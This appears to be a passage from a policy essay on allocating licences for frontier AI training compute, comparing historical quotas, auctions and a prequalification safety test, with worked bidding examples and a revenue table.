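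A small, fixed group could also influence its regulator more easily. The regulator would depend on five companies for data, and would probably hire from them and lose staff to them. It would also struggle to punish any of them, since suspending one would stop a fifth of the country's frontier training.

Stan made a related complaint about the secret US review of new models. Mowshowitz rejects that sort of complaint about the California bill that would cap research compute, because the bill exempts smaller developers. That defence wouldn't work for a quota, since every licence given to an established company is one that a newcomer can't have.

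Auctions also have a weakness, because a treasury that received billions a year from training licences would have a reason to oppose a lower cap or the suspension of a company that paid a lot for its licences. Putting the money into a fund that the government could not use for its ordinary budget would reduce that incentive.

### Neither history nor price selects for safety

Established developers have published safety policies, test results and incident reports that an inspector can read, while a newcomer may have little more than promises. This is a fair reason to ask newcomers for evidence, but a formula based on past compute does not use that record, because it counts operations regardless of how carefully the developer used them.

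In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published an expert panel's safety grades for seven developers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. The grades partly match size, since the three largest users of compute at the end of 2025 had the three best grades. But Anthropic came first with about two thirds of OpenAI's chips, and Meta, with a D, would have received 16 units of a 100-unit cap, close to Anthropic's 19. The grades are rough because they rested partly on what each company chose to disclose, but they measure safety, which a chip count does not.

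Allocating licences by past compute can even penalise safety testing. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute. One uses 10 for safety tests and 90 for training, while the other uses 2 for safety tests and 98 for training. If officials count only training compute, the first gets 48 per cent of the licences and the second gets 52 per cent.

Bids have a similar flaw. A developer's highest bid is roughly

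bid = profit from the run − spending on safety − expected penalties

Suppose a training run is worth 10 to each of two developers. The careful one spends 3 on safety and can bid up to 7 for a licence. The careless one spends 1 and can bid up to 9, so it wins the auction.

Penalties can reverse this. If an accident costs its developer 40, and the chance of one is 1 per cent for the careful developer and 10 per cent for the careless one, the careful developer bids 6.6 and the careless one only 5. But a company can't pay more than it has. If both would be bankrupt after losing 10, the expected penalties fall to 0.1 and 1, the bids are 6.9 and 8, and the careless developer wins again. The worst accidents feared from AI would cost far more than any company owns, so an auction could not rely on liability to pick the safer bidder.

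### A safety test before the allocation

The usual answer is prequalification, in which applicants must pass a test before they can compete for a licence. Trade officials routinely require this. For example, American dairy importers must prove that they trade in dairy before they can enter the licence lottery, although the test covers their business and not the quality of their products.

For AI training, a regulator would first publish the standard. Applicants would then show, for example, that they could protect a model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities and stop a run if something went wrong. Independent evaluators would check the evidence and pass or fail each applicant. The government would then allocate licences among those who had passed, by auction, by lot or according to past activity. Since every bidder in an auction would have met the standard, the government could allocate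 by price without rewarding a company for falling below it. An auction could still favour a company that did the minimum over one that did more, unless the government also weighted the licences by risk.

The test would reduce the number of bidders. In the worked example, six developers submit seven bids for five runs, and the highest losing bid sets the price for all five. The table shows what happens if some developers fail it.

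| Developers that pass | Bids | Runs sold | Price per run | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E and N | 7 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| All but N | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All but N and E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

E never wins a run, but its absence costs the treasury 20 in the third row, because the remaining developers have nobody to outbid and get their licences free. A minimum price of 3 would bring in 15 in the third row and 12 in the fourth. The regulator should not lower the standard to attract more bidders, since the test exists to enforce that standard.

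The government could instead make the test cheaper. N's run is worth 8 to it and the price is 5, so N expects to gain 3 if it passes. If the test costs 1 and N thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of passing, its expected gain before paying for the test is 0.9, so N won't take the test. The government could sensibly pay N's costs, because a 30 per cent chance of raising revenue from 20 to 25 is worth 1.5, which is more than the test costs.

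Under historical allocation, officials must decide who gets the share of a developer that fails the test. If B fails and they divide its 25 units among the others in proportion, A's share rises from 40 to 53 and C's from 20 to 27. Neither can do an extra run with its larger share, so only three runs go ahead instead of four. Each established developer would also have a reason to lobby for a test that its rivals would fail. Auctioning B's units or putting them in a reserve for newcomers would avoid both problems.

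The wording of the standard would need as much scrutiny as the formula. If a regulator required two years' experience with frontier models, it would in effect restore grandfathering. Newcomers could demonstrate most of the same skills on models below the cap. For the rest, such as handling a model with dangerous abilities, the regulator could set exercises for all applicants, including established developers.

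No test before training can cover the model itself, which does not exist yet. The licence would therefore have to let the regulator check the model during the run and suspend training if it found a serious problem. If a developer lost its whole payment when the regulator stopped its run, it would have a strong reason to hide bad results. The government could refund the unused part of the payment if the developer reported the problem itself, and keep the money if an inspector found it first.
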